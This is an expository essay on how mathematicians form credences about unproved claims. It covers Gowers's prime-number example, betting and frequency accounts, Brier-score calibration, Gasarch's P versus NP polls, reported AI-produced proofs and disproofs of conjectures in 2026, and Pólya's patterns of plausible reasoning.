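# How people judge unproved mathematical claims, and whether a formal theory can do the same

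## What does it mean to be uncertain about something logic already settles?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts, such as whether a particular large number is prime. The definition of a prime and the rules of arithmetic fix the answer, so the person asking lacks only the time or the method to work it out, whereas someone unsure about tomorrow's weather is missing facts about the world. Mathematicians are in this position for most of their working lives. They judge unproved claims likely or doubtful and plan years of work around those judgments. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to say what the judgments mean and how a person or program with limited time should form them.

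In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2023) asks how likely a particular number is to be prime before he calculates it. The number is 1,000,000 plus the five-digit number formed by digits 201 to 205 of 2^1200, which has 362 digits. The prime number theorem gives the density of primes near a large number n as about 1/ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm. This density is about 1/13.82, or 7.2%, at 1,000,000 and barely changes by 1,100,000, the upper limit for the sum, so Gowers puts the chance at about 7%. He then does the calculation and finds that the digits are 06441 and that the sum, 1,006,441, is prime.

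Nothing in the recipe is random. Gowers considers an easier version, in which he picks a whole number between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 at random, but he sees that someone might call this a cheat, since a random choice naturally gives a random result. The digits of 2^1200 allow only one result, and it was prime before anyone checked. The 7% was Gowers's credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1, and it reflected how much he had worked out so far.

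*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes logical uncertainty from empirical uncertainty with the example of a computer whose program the observer knows. He may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss that he did not see, and he cannot work out how the coin fell by thinking. He may instead be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, which he has not worked out but could by thinking alone.

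Thinking can also change a credence without settling the question. The number 1,006,441 ends in 1, so neither 2 nor 5 divides it. Every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, four of the ten possible last digits, so primes are two and a half times as common among numbers with those endings, and the 7% credence that this number is prime rises to about 18%. Its digits add up to 16, which is not a multiple of 3, so 3 does not divide it either, and the credence rises to about 27%. Trying all 168 primes below 1,000 settles the question, because a composite number this size must have a prime factor no larger than its square root, about 1,003. A bounded reasoner, meaning a person or program with limited time and memory for working out consequences, may have to stop and act at any point in this process.

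Nobody has a routine like trial division for settling most interesting claims. Mathematicians settle them with a proof, a chain of steps from accepted axioms by accepted rules of deduction. Gowers points out that the proofs in journals are closer to blueprints, with enough detail to convince experts that a complete formal proof exists, and some are so intricate that doubt about them remains reasonable. A conjecture is a precise claim put forward without a proof. The Riemann hypothesis is about where a certain function equals zero, and it has strong consequences for how evenly the primes are spread. It was a conjecture from 1859 until 20 November 2026, when, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic published a proof he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines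 of Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof's logic, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

An undecidable sentence is one that a given set of axioms can neither prove nor refute, so even unlimited time spent deducing from those axioms would leave the question open. Whether 1,006,441 is prime is not undecidable, because a finite calculation settles it. With a conjecture, one often cannot tell in advance whether it is undecidable. Gowers acknowledged in 2023 that the normality of π (the claim that every string of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as chance would suggest) might be unprovable.

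### What "probably true" could mean

Gowers defends calling a claim "probably true" even though its truth or falsity is fixed. He compares it to a coin that someone has tossed and covered with a hand. The coin already shows heads or tails, but one half is still a sensible credence for anyone who has not looked. For the coin, that number comes from a frequency, since coins like it land heads about half the time.

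The same account works for 1,006,441. The recipe is one of many Gowers could have used, such as starting at the 130th digit of 2^1200 or taking the digits of √2 in places 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500. About 7% of the numbers such recipes produce are prime. The recipes have to be alike in the right way. Taking the last five digits of 2^1200 would have guaranteed an even number, and taking five consecutive digits of 1/7 can give only six results, none of them prime once added to 1,000,000.

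But the frequency depends on which claims we count as alike. The number 1,006,441 is one of the numbers near one million, 7% of which are prime. It is also one of those not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and 27% of these are prime. In a class containing only the number itself, which is prime, the frequency is 100%. For primes, we can at least say which classes a given amount of calculation has shown a number to belong to. Before 2026, it was unclear whether to group the Riemann hypothesis with claims about similar functions, claims that had survived trillions of numerical checks, or claims that nobody had been able to settle in a century, and there was no reliable frequency for any of these groups.

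Treating a credence as a betting price avoids the choice of class. Gowers observes that mathematicians, if pressed, might turn their "probably" into odds they would accept. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a share that pays $1 if a claim is true and nothing if it is false, and they take a reasoner's credence to be the price at which the reasoner will buy or sell the share. A share in the primality of Gowers's number would have cost 7 cents. The price makes sense for any claim, but the bet pays only when somebody settles the claim. That took moments for 1,006,441 and 167 years for the Riemann hypothesis, and it may never happen for an undecidable sentence. What a sensible person would pay therefore depends partly on whether and when a proof will arrive, which is a different question from whether the claim is true.

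Franklin (2020), in *Bayesian perspectives on mathematical practice*, holds that a body of evidence supports a conclusion to a fixed degree, whoever is weighing it, much as axioms imply a theorem but less conclusively. He compares this to a jury's judgment, which can be right or wrong about whether the evidence amounts to proof beyond reasonable doubt. The degree usually has no exact number, but it does when the only relevant evidence is a proportion. If all that anyone knows about a patient is that a drug cures 89% of people with the disease, the evidence supports a cure to degree 0.89. Gowers's 7% fits this pattern well. Franklin's view also lets us say that someone who would have paid 90 cents for the share misjudged the evidence, which the betting account alone does not.

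Franklin asks why the support for an unproved mathematical claim can be less than 1. Evidence that entails a conclusion should support it to degree 1, and in mathematics the facts already in hand typically do entail the claim, although nobody knows it yet. The recipe and the rules of arithmetic, for example, entailed from the start that 1,006,441 was prime. Franklin replies that two propositions can stand in more than one logical relation at once. Before the Greeks developed deductive geometry, a person who had measured many equilateral triangles had good inductive grounds for expecting the next one to have equal angles. The later deduction added a second reason for the same conclusion without weakening the first. This seems right as an account of why the old evidence was good, but it does not produce the numbers. Where numbers apply, Franklin uses the usual axioms of probability, which assign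 1 to anything the evidence entails, as if the reasoner already knew every consequence of what he believes (philosophers call this idealisation logical omniscience).

Gowers proposes that, at least for the big conjectures, mathematicians are estimating whether a certain kind of reason exists, rather than whether the conjecture is true. To call a conjecture probably true is to judge that its failure would be an outrageous coincidence, that such coincidences do not happen in mathematics without a reason, and that there is probably no such reason. This sounds like the way mathematicians talk about their conjectures. But as Gowers acknowledges, whether a reason exists is also a fixed matter, so the proposal replaces one judgement about a fixed matter with another. He responds by returning to frequencies, arguing that few apparent miracles like this one turn out to have an explanation. That brings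 back the problem of choosing which cases to compare, and the choice changes as a mathematician learns more about the conjecture. The proposal also helps little with the prime 1,006,441, because a number like this needs no special reason to be either prime or composite.

### What the judgements are for

All of these accounts have problems, but mathematicians cannot wait for a better one. Solving a problem takes a long time, and Gowers argues that nobody can spend that time well without opinions about which claims are likely to be true and which are likely to have easy proofs. Mathematicians need these opinions most in the middle of a proof. Someone who wants to show that P implies Q will often look for a lemma, an intermediate claim R, such that P implies R and R implies Q. There may be several candidates. A stronger R makes the step to Q easier and the step from P harder, and it is more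 likely to be false. The mathematician has to decide which candidate to try first and then, every few hours or weeks, whether to give it up.

A wrong guess can still be useful. Early in his career, Gowers spent a long time trying to prove a claim about Banach spaces, a family of mostly infinite-dimensional spaces studied in analysis, but the claim had an ingenious counterexample. Some of the ideas from the failed attempt helped him solve other problems. On some questions, it hardly matters whether a mathematician guesses that the claim is true or false, because trying to build a counterexample and seeing why each attempt fails is a good way to find a proof.

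The choice of problem matters more when someone else's time is at stake. Franklin describes a supervisor choosing a problem for a doctoral student. The problem must be unsolved, nobody else should be about to solve it, and the student must have a fair prospect of solving at least part of it in three years. Few unsolved problems meet the last condition, and it is hard to tell which. A grant referee makes much the same judgement about a team and a budget.

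Here the credence is in "this person can prove it with these resources", which can be low even when the credence in the claim itself is very high. Franklin's example in 2020 was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Most people who had considered it strongly believed it, but few expected a proof soon. A supervisor who confused the two credences could give a student a true conjecture that the student had no realistic chance of proving. Estimates of this second kind also go out of date faster than they used to. The Hindustan Times counted hundreds of long-standing open problems that people had solved with AI between September and late November 2026, so it is hard to say which problems nobody else is about to solve.

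### Calibration and the Brier score

If careers depend on these credences, it matters how good they are. The usual test is calibration, which means that about 70% of the claims to which a person gives 70% should turn out true. A reasoner whose 30% claims come true 80% of the time, an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, is a poor guide. Calibration alone is a weak test, however. Someone who gives every whole number between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 a 7.2% chance of being prime is very well calibrated, but these credences don't help anyone tell which of the numbers are prime.

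The Brier score also gives credit for telling claims apart. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it for weather forecasts, at a time when meteorologists had been arguing for half a century about how to mark them. In its modern form, for claims that are either true or false, it is

B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

where N is the number of claims, pᵢ is the credence in claim i, and xᵢ is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. A person who answers 0.5 to everything gets 0.25. (Brier's original version ran from 0 to 2, double the modern one.)

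In 2023 Gowers wrote, stressing that he was no expert on the subject, that he would give the Riemann hypothesis at least a 90% chance of being true. If it is true, a credence of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, which is excellent. His 0.07 for the number that turned out to be 1,006,441 scores (0.07 − 1)² ≈ 0.86, which is very poor.

The 7% was still the better founded of the two. Suppose he had used a hundred such recipes and seven of the resulting numbers had been prime. A credence of 0.07 each time would have scored 0.86 on those seven and about 0.005 on the other ninety-three, for an average of 0.065 (lower is better). Someone who said 0.99 every time would have beaten him easily on 1,006,441 but averaged 0.91 over the hundred. In the long run, the best single number to repeat is the true frequency, but on any one claim the best score goes to whoever gave the most extreme credence in the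 direction that turned out to be right.

Averaged over many numbers, the score also improves with extra thought, even among reasoners who are all well calibrated. A reasoner who knows only the density of primes near one million averages about 0.067. One who also checks the last digit, assigning 0 to numbers whose ending rules out a prime and 0.18 to the rest, averages about 0.059. Ruling out multiples of 3 as well lowers the average to 0.053, and a reasoner who finishes every calculation scores 0.

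The Riemann hypothesis cannot be repeated a hundred times like a coin toss. If it were proved, a credence of 0.6 would have a squared error of 0.16 and a credence of 0.99 would have one of 0.0001, but the proof alone could not show which of these, or Gowers's 0.9, was the right response to the evidence of 2023. Testing whether mathematicians judge well requires pooling many different claims and using credences recorded before anyone knew the answers. Such records are hard to find, partly because mathematicians seldom give numbers and instead say "probably" or "almost certainly", which cannot be scored this way.

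## How often have mathematicians' expectations turned out right?

The computer scientist William Gasarch has polled his field three times on P versus NP, an open question. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. The question is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most researchers think not, partly because they have searched for decades without finding a fast method for the hardest problems in NP.

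The first poll, *The P=?NP Poll* (Gasarch 2002), drew exactly 100 answers over six months from newsgroups and emails. In the second, *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74* (Gasarch 2012), people again answered in their own words. The third, *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (Gasarch 2019), used an online form that offered only yes and no.

| Poll | Respondents | Question | P ≠ NP | P = NP | P ≠ NP among those who chose a side |
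|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | How will it be resolved? | 61 (61%) | 9 | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | Do you think P = NP or not? (other answers welcome) | 126 (83%) | 12 | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | Does P = NP? (yes or no) | 109 (88%) | 15 | 88% |

The share of respondents who thought P ≠ NP rose from 61% in 2002 to 88% in 2019. Gasarch took this as a sign that the field had matured, though he also suspected that the online form contributed. Among respondents who chose a side, the share who thought P ≠ NP barely changed. The overall share rose mainly because fewer people declined to choose. In 2002, 22 of the 100 respondents offered no opinion, and the 2019 form had no box for that.

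In 2012, 21 of Gasarch's respondents had won a major prize or belonged to a national academy, and 17 of them (81%) thought P ≠ NP, about the same share as everyone else. In 2019 he reported 99% for experts, meaning people known to have thought seriously about the problem, and 87% for the rest, but he didn't say how many experts there were. These two figures cannot both be exact. Only 15 of the 124 respondents answered that P = NP. One of them would round to 1% of the experts only if there were at least 67 experts. That would leave at most 57 other respondents, and the other 14 who answered P = NP would be about a quarter of them, not 13%. Gasarch warned that his percentages were approximate, so it seems safest to read the 99% as "nearly all".

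Some summaries of the 2019 poll give the main result as 80% and others as 88%. Both numbers are in the paper, but they come from different questions. Of all 124 respondents, 88% said no to "Does P = NP?". The 80% comes from a question that Gasarch put only to people who believed that P ≠ NP. He asked them to imagine three eminent theorists telling them that somebody had settled the problem, but not which way. Of the 89 who replied, 72 stuck with P ≠ NP and 17 switched.

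Switching can be reasonable because the news that someone had settled the question would itself be evidence for P = NP. One clever algorithm could prove P = NP overnight, whereas a proof that P ≠ NP seemed very far off. Gasarch said he would have switched. Several respondents objected that the three theorists he named all believed P ≠ NP, which made that result more likely in the story.

### What a poll can show

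If 88% of theorists believe P ≠ NP, each of them might be almost certain or only slightly inclined that way, so the percentage doesn't measure how strongly they believe it. In 2012 Scott Aaronson said he believed P ≠ NP as strongly as he believed that a 500-foot robotic marmoset from Venus would not eat him the next day. András Salamon also answered that P ≠ NP in 2019, but he aimed to spend one working day in ten exploring what would follow if P = NP. The poll counts the two opinions equally. Some of the answers were also careless. Two people who answered P = NP in 2019 also said that the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of harder classes, does not collapse, but if P = NP, the whole hierarchy collapses into P.

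A poll also can't show that the majority is right, because the respondents have read the same papers and talked to each other. Lane Hemaspaandra, who edits the column in which the polls appeared, introduced the 2012 results with a list of beliefs that most theorists had held earlier in his career. One concerned IP, the class of problems whose answers a powerful but untrustworthy prover can demonstrate by answering a checker's questions. Most theorists had thought that IP could not possibly contain every problem solvable with a modest amount of memory, but Adi Shamir proved that it does. Two other majority beliefs on the list were also disproved.

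Opinion has reversed on the last belief on Hemaspaandra's list, that P ≠ BPP, without a proof either way. BPP is roughly the set of problems a computer can solve quickly if it may toss coins and make occasional mistakes. All 13 people who commented on the question in 2012 thought that P = BPP, meaning that coin tosses don't let a computer solve any more problems quickly. In 2019 Gasarch put the share who thought so at 98% among experts and 60% among the rest.

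Opinion on P versus NP may also have changed since 2019. Twyman's *Another AI Breakthrough* passes on an explainer by the AI model Claude about an OpenAI algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in NP. The algorithm is faster than the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption, allows. According to this second-hand account, Ryan Williams of MIT said that computer scientists should now give more weight to P = NP.

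### Expectations and outcomes

To check whether mathematicians' expectations turn out right, we need settled claims and a record of what people expected beforehand. In 2023, Gowers put the probability that the Riemann hypothesis was true at 90% or more. His view was the usual one. After the hypothesis was proved in November 2026, Understanding AI reported that mathematicians had assumed it for decades and were not surprised by the conclusion.

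More often, named experts said which way they leaned without giving a number. According to the Unique Games Conjecture, if P ≠ NP then no fast algorithm can even come close to the best solutions of a family of constraint puzzles called Unique Games. In the 2012 poll, Paul Beame predicted that within about a decade somebody would find a fairly fast algorithm that beat this limit. Nobody did, and in October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture, which the blogger thezvi (2026) included in a roundup of results.

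Hadwiger's conjecture of 1943 is harder to score. It concerns how many colours are needed to colour the points of a graph, which is a set of points with some pairs joined by lines, so that joined points always differ. Hadwiger conjectured that t − 1 colours are enough if no amount of deleting points and lines and merging joined points can turn the graph into t points that are all joined to each other. This would extend the four colour theorem for maps. *Beyond Halfway to Hadwiger's Conjecture* (Liu and Luo, 2026) still described the conjecture as open in September. OpenAI then disproved it. According to *Independence number and odd dominating models* (2026), the counterexamples all have independence number 2, meaning that among any three points at least two are joined.

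The same paper quotes the graph theorist Paul Seymour, who had written that if the conjecture held for graphs with independence number 2, it probably held for all graphs. Because it fails for those graphs, the outcome can't count for or against his judgement, except that he had picked out the right graphs to examine. Kühn, Sauermann, Steiner and Wigderson had already disproved a stronger version, the odd Hadwiger conjecture, with counterexamples that also have independence number 2, which was a reason to trust the original conjecture less.

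In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best arrangement, so that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than n. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. In The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, Will Sawin estimated that the new construction gains about 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles. The mathematician Thomas Bloom explained in the same article that people had missed the construction partly because they would have had to go against Erdős's opinion and put serious time into a disproof.

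For other claims, we know that somebody proposed them but not how firmly anyone believed them. According to the Jacobian conjecture, if a polynomial function moves the points of a space around, and its Jacobian determinant (a measure of local stretching) is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial function can undo the move. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic produced a counterexample in three dimensions, which Epoch AI (2026) dates to 19 July. It left the two-dimensional case open. Stephen Smale had included the conjecture in his 1998 list of problems for the next century, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*. Its place on that list is evidence that the problem matters, but much weaker evidence that Smale expected the conjecture to be true.

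The Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture is about sending goods through a network with limited capacity. In 1999 researchers showed that a plan that splits deliveries across several routes can be turned into one that keeps each delivery whole, without too much extra congestion. Michel Goemans then suggested that the change need not raise the cost either. In July 2026 Dmitry Rybin of the company Autokernel published a counterexample from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro. Happy Mag's *A layman’s guide to the ancient but basic maths problem* describes the network, which has seven points, nine connections and three deliveries. The split plan costs 58, and every acceptable whole plan costs at least 60. Anyone can check this by going through eight combinations of routes.

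Chris Bowman-Scargill of the University of York, quoted in HuffPost Greece's *Το ChatGPT κατέρριψε μαθηματική εικασία 30 ετών* (2026), recalled a standing joke that almost every conjecture in graph theory turns out false. He said that patterns in number theory and algebra often carry over from simple cases to complicated ones, whereas graphs can change character drastically as they grow. The cycle double cover conjecture is an exception in graph theory, since OpenAI proved it, as covered in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. The Jacobian conjecture is an exception in algebra.

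Quanta Magazine has described three other disproved conjectures as widely believed. *A 53-Year-Old Network Coloring Conjecture Is Disproved* covers Hedetniemi's conjecture, and *Two Students Unravel a Widely Believed Math Conjecture* (2023) covers one about Apollonian circles, which are packings of circles that touch one another. The third, the bunkbed conjecture, is about a graph with two identical layers, like bunks, from which one deletes lines at random. Quanta reported in 2024 that mathematicians had thought for decades that a path between two points on the same bunk must be at least as likely to survive as a path to the other bunk. All three reports came out after the disproofs, and they may have overstated how widely the conjectures were believed because that makes a better story.

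Matrix multiplication is a similar case. The textbook method for multiplying two n × n grids of numbers takes about n³ steps, and many hoped that better methods could bring the exponent arbitrarily close to 2. OpenAI proved in October 2026 that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable and in November that no lower exponent is. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that Aaronson was less surprised by the number than by the prospect of proving any limit above 2. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun has claimed that the exponent is 2, which contradicts OpenAI's result. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), OpenAI has a computer-checked proof of its limit for methods that avoid division.

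| Claim | Expectation | When and where recorded | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | At least 90% likely to be true | Gowers, 2023 | True (November 2026) |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Beame expected an algorithm to beat its limits | Gasarch, 2012 | True (October 2026) |
| Cycle double cover conjecture | Conjectured; strength of belief not recorded | Scientific American, after the proof | True (July 2026) |
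| Jacobian conjecture, three or more dimensions | On Smale's list of major problems | 1998, in SciTechDaily | False (July 2026) |
| Erdős unit distance conjecture | Erdős thought it true | 1946, in The Decoder | False (May 2026) |
| Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture | Goemans suggested it | After the 1999 result, in Happy Mag | False (July 2026) |
| Hadwiger's conjecture | Seymour: probably true if true for independence number 2 | Before the disproof, in *Independence number and odd dominating models* | False (October 2026) |
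| Matrix multiplication exponent is 2 | Conjectured; strength of belief not recorded | Kasanmascheff, after the proof | False: it is 9/4 (November 2026) |
| Bunkbed conjecture | Thought true for decades | Quanta Magazine, after the disproof | False (2024) |
| Apollonian circle conjecture | Widely believed | Quanta Magazine, after the disproof | False (2023) |
| Hedetniemi's conjecture | Many experts supposed it true | Quanta Magazine, after the disproof | False (2019) |

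Eight of the eleven claims are false, but they are not a random sample, so they don't show that mathematicians' beliefs are usually wrong. Only one row includes a credence that we could grade with the Brier score.

I left out one candidate.

The October release also included a faster method for multiplying whole numbers, and thezvi's roundup reproduces a thread that ranks this and the Hadwiger result as the most shocking of the batch. But an AI wrote the thread and didn't name any mathematician who had expected the old speed limit to stand, whereas for Hadwiger's conjecture there is at least Seymour's remark.

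### The October 2026 release as a test

A large batch of problems chosen before anyone knew the answers should be a fairer test than a list of famous surprises. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had posed. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. They also count 78 counterexamples, or 21% of the 372.

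The 21% is not a reliable measure of how often mathematicians' beliefs failed, partly because counterexamples may be easier to find than proofs. Chavez Calva (2026) argues in *Counterexample Machines* that a general proof has to cover infinitely many cases, while one explicit exception is enough to disprove a claim, and that AI models are unusually good at proposing and discarding candidates.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that all 4,000 problems were conjectures that people believed, and that the model refuted 78 and proved 294, so that 21% of its 372 results were counterexamples. The published totals would be the same whether 200 (5%) or 1,000 (25%) of the conjectures were false, but the success rates would differ. If 200 were false, the model would have refuted 39% of the false conjectures and proved 8% of the true ones. If 1,000 were false, it would have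 refuted 8% of the false ones and proved 10% of the true ones.

Counterexamples are not always easy to find. Hadwiger's conjecture stood for 83 years, and the unit distance construction needed advanced number theory. But Bloom's account of the unit distance problem suggests another reason for a high count of counterexamples. If people who believe a conjecture seldom try to refute it, false conjectures accumulate, and a new search for counterexamples can refute them. A model that tries both to prove and to refute each conjecture would find many of these counterexamples early, and their share of the results might then fall in later batches.

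Mathematicians also had no settled view of what the answer to many open problems would be. The chromatic number of the plane is the smallest number of colours that can cover the plane so that no two points an inch apart have the same colour. Самойлова (2026) reported in *Внутренняя модель OpenAI получила 372 новых решения математических задач* that the release showed this number is not five. This contradicted only the people who had expected five. Similarly, a counterexample can answer a question that someone posed without expecting either answer.

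Some of the other 79% of the results may also have overturned a belief, but by a general argument, because Leech and colleagues class a result as general if it either proves or disproves a universal statement. One general result in the release is a negative answer to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem: no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. No single equation could have established this, but the form of the proof doesn't show whether people expected the answer.

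Knowing which problems remained unsolved would help, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not identify them. The company also published only the results it judged significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so even the 9% success rate (372 out of 4,000) is uncertain. Epoch AI's benchmark of Erdős problems avoids this by fixing the problems in advance and reporting the results for all of them. It is meant to compare AI models, so to test mathematicians in the same way, someone would also have to record the favoured answer to each problem, and how strongly people favoured it, before the models started.

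### Forecasts of when

Mathematicians correctly expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, but the proof came much sooner than they expected. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, suggested in October 2026 that people and AI together might prove it by 2050. It was proved the following month. Some forecasters had until recently expected it to remain unproved until 2035.

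Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave a 10% chance that another of the Millennium problems would be solved by the end of 2026. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. The forecast missed, with a squared error of 0.81, nearly as bad as Gowers's 0.86 for his prime, but one miss does not show poor judgement in either case.

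Experts had also misjudged the order in which results would come. The October release included a proof that Riemann's function has no zeros in part of the region that would have none if the hypothesis were true. According to Leech and colleagues, Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the full hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told the Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see even the weaker result in his lifetime.

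Some forecasts for P versus NP erred in the other direction, putting the answer too early. Of the 74 people who gave Gasarch a date in 2002, 17 expected an answer by the end of 2019. Beame recalled a 1986 magazine article that quoted two leading researchers, Michael Sipser and Ronald Graham, as expecting one by 2000. The share of respondents who expected an answer before 2100 fell from 62% in 2002 to 53% in 2012, then rose to 66% in 2019. The rise amazed Gasarch, who knew of little or no progress in between.

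Stephen Fenner did better in 2002, when he said he would bet $5,000 that the problem would stay open for five years, $1,000 for ten, $500 for twenty and $200 for forty. He would have won the first three bets. It makes sense that he would bet less on longer periods, even though he thought nobody would ever solve the problem.

It is harder to judge when a claim will be proved than whether it is true, because the timing depends on ideas that nobody has had yet. Aaronson made this point in the 2012 poll, borrowing it from the physicist David Deutsch, and said he could not tell whether a proof was decades, centuries or millennia away. The timing also depends on whether people or computers will be looking for the proof. In 2019 Bogdan Grechuk told Gasarch that within 20 years a mathematician's role would be to press a button and see whether the computer found a proof.

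Once a proof appears, people can also judge how likely it is to be correct. While others were still checking Alpöge's code for the Riemann hypothesis, James Maynard of Oxford said he was 98 or 99% certain that it was right, in a New York Times report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. His remaining doubt was partly about whether the code proved the intended statement, because a checker only confirms the statement it is given. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that later checks covered this point too and found the proof correct. Maynard's confidence came more from the reliability of the software than from the plausibility of the hypothesis, so it is not evidence of how well he judges unproved claims.

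### Flawed proofs and missing records

Mathematicians often remark that flawed proofs tend to have true conclusions. If they are right, they must have good grounds for their beliefs apart from the proofs they write down. The October release offers a little support for their remark. Within four days, OpenAI had repaired 14 of the 17 flawed proofs, preserving their conclusions, and withdrawn the other three, whose conclusions may still be true.

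Other flawed proofs fit the pattern less well. The distinguished mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner published arguments for the Jacobian conjecture that contained subtle errors, and the general conjecture is false. Ron Fagin of IBM told Gasarch in 2002 that he had proved at least twice that NP equals the related class co-NP, and at least twice that it does not, so at least two of his proofs had a false conclusion. One of the proofs went unrefuted for three days and fooled some very smart people.

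The survival rate therefore depends on which flawed proofs we count. Private attempts like Fagin's usually leave no record, and those that reach print have already seemed plausible to the author and referees. Errors in papers that nobody reads may never be found, whether the theorems are true or false.

The record of conjectures is skewed towards famous cases. People write about a belief that lasted for decades and then turned out to be false, but when somebody guesses a lemma and proves it a few days later, nobody records the guess. Hemaspaandra chose his examples to show that intuition can fail, so they are no guide to how often it succeeds. Schlesinger, in *Disproved Conjectures*, lists many conjectures that failed but warns that people did not necessarily believe all of them beforehand. The famous cases are also unusually hard, since an easy conjecture gets settled before it can become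 famous. Mathematicians could be very good at everyday guesses and much worse at the few that are hard to settle.

A proper test needs credences recorded in advance, but the polls, bets and forecasts above record yes-or-no opinions, stakes or dates. Gasarch's 2019 poll comes closest, with answers to nine yes-or-no questions about the theory of computation. Large majorities agreed on some questions, while others split almost evenly. For instance, 52 people said a computer can always tell quickly whether two graphs have the same structure, and 56 said it can't. When someone settles one of these questions, we can compare the answer with the majority's and with the experts', but we can't learn from a count of votes how sure any of the voters were.

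## What evidence do mathematicians use when they have no proof?

Mathematicians who call an unproved claim "probably true" can usually give reasons. In his 1954 book *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning*, the mathematician George Pólya wrote out the most common kinds of reason as patterns, much as logicians write out the rules of deduction. Gowers takes up three of them. A claim becomes much more credible when a surprising consequence of it turns out to be true, but only slightly more credible when the consequence was likely anyway. It also becomes more credible when somebody proves a similar claim.

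### Pólya's patterns

The difference between surprising and unsurprising consequences follows from Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a credence in the light of evidence. Suppose that claim A implies claim B, and that a mathematician checks B and finds it true. Either A is true, which guarantees B, or A is false and B holds anyway. Before the check, the probability that A was true was P(A), and the probability that A was false and B true was P(not A) × P(B | not A), where P(B | not A) means the probability of B if A is false. Only these two cases survive the check, and the new credence in A is its share of their total:

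P(A | B) = P(A) / [P(A) + P(not A) × P(B | not A)]

With a starting credence of 0.5 in A, confirming B raises the credence to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), or about 0.95, if B had only a 5% chance of holding without A. If that chance was 90%, the credence rises only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.53.

Weak evidence can add up. If A starts at a credence of 0.5, confirming ten consequences that each had a 90% chance of holding even if A were false would raise it to about 0.74, and confirming a hundred would raise it above 0.999. But these figures assume that the checks are independent if A is false. Mathematical checks seldom are, because whatever makes a false claim hold for one number often makes it hold for the next.

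Gowers calls this reasoning pseudo-Bayesian, since mathematicians seldom put numbers on their beliefs. The formula also doesn't specify how likely B would have been without A. Mathematicians have to judge that themselves, and the conclusion depends mostly on their judgement.

Pólya justified the argument from similar claims more tentatively. If A and B resemble each other, perhaps some more general claim H implies both. A proof of B then makes H more credible, which makes A more credible. Suppose H has a 30% chance of being true, and that if H is false, A and B each have an independent 30% chance of being true. The credence in A starts at 51% and rises to 71% when somebody proves B. If A and B only look alike and no such H implies both, the proof of B is no evidence for A.

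Similar cases can also lower confidence. Internet security depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of large numbers. Experts think factoring is hard, but according to Gowers, they believe this much less firmly than P ≠ NP. One reason is that factoring doesn't seem to be among the hardest problems in NP. The problem of telling whether two graphs have the same structure didn't seem to be among them either, and László Babai found an unexpectedly fast method for it.

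### Goldbach's conjecture

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It was open when Gowers discussed it in 2023, and there were no reports of a proof by early December 2026. Computers have confirmed it for every even number up to 4 × 10^18, but these checks are not the main reason mathematicians are so confident of it.

The philosopher Alan Baker argued in 2007 that such checks do not raise mathematicians' confidence much, and should not. Almost all whole numbers are larger than any a computer can reach, he reasoned, so the checked cases are a biased sample. Franklin replies that a biased sample still supports modest conclusions, such as that the next even number will also be a sum of two primes, and gives some support to bolder ones. Someone who has seen only European swans likewise has some reason, though not a secure one, to think that all swans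 are white. Gowers thinks how much the checks count depends on the problem. Number theory has a few claims whose first counterexample is enormous, and he thinks that most mathematicians who knew only about the checks would call Goldbach's conjecture probably true but worry that it might be one of these.

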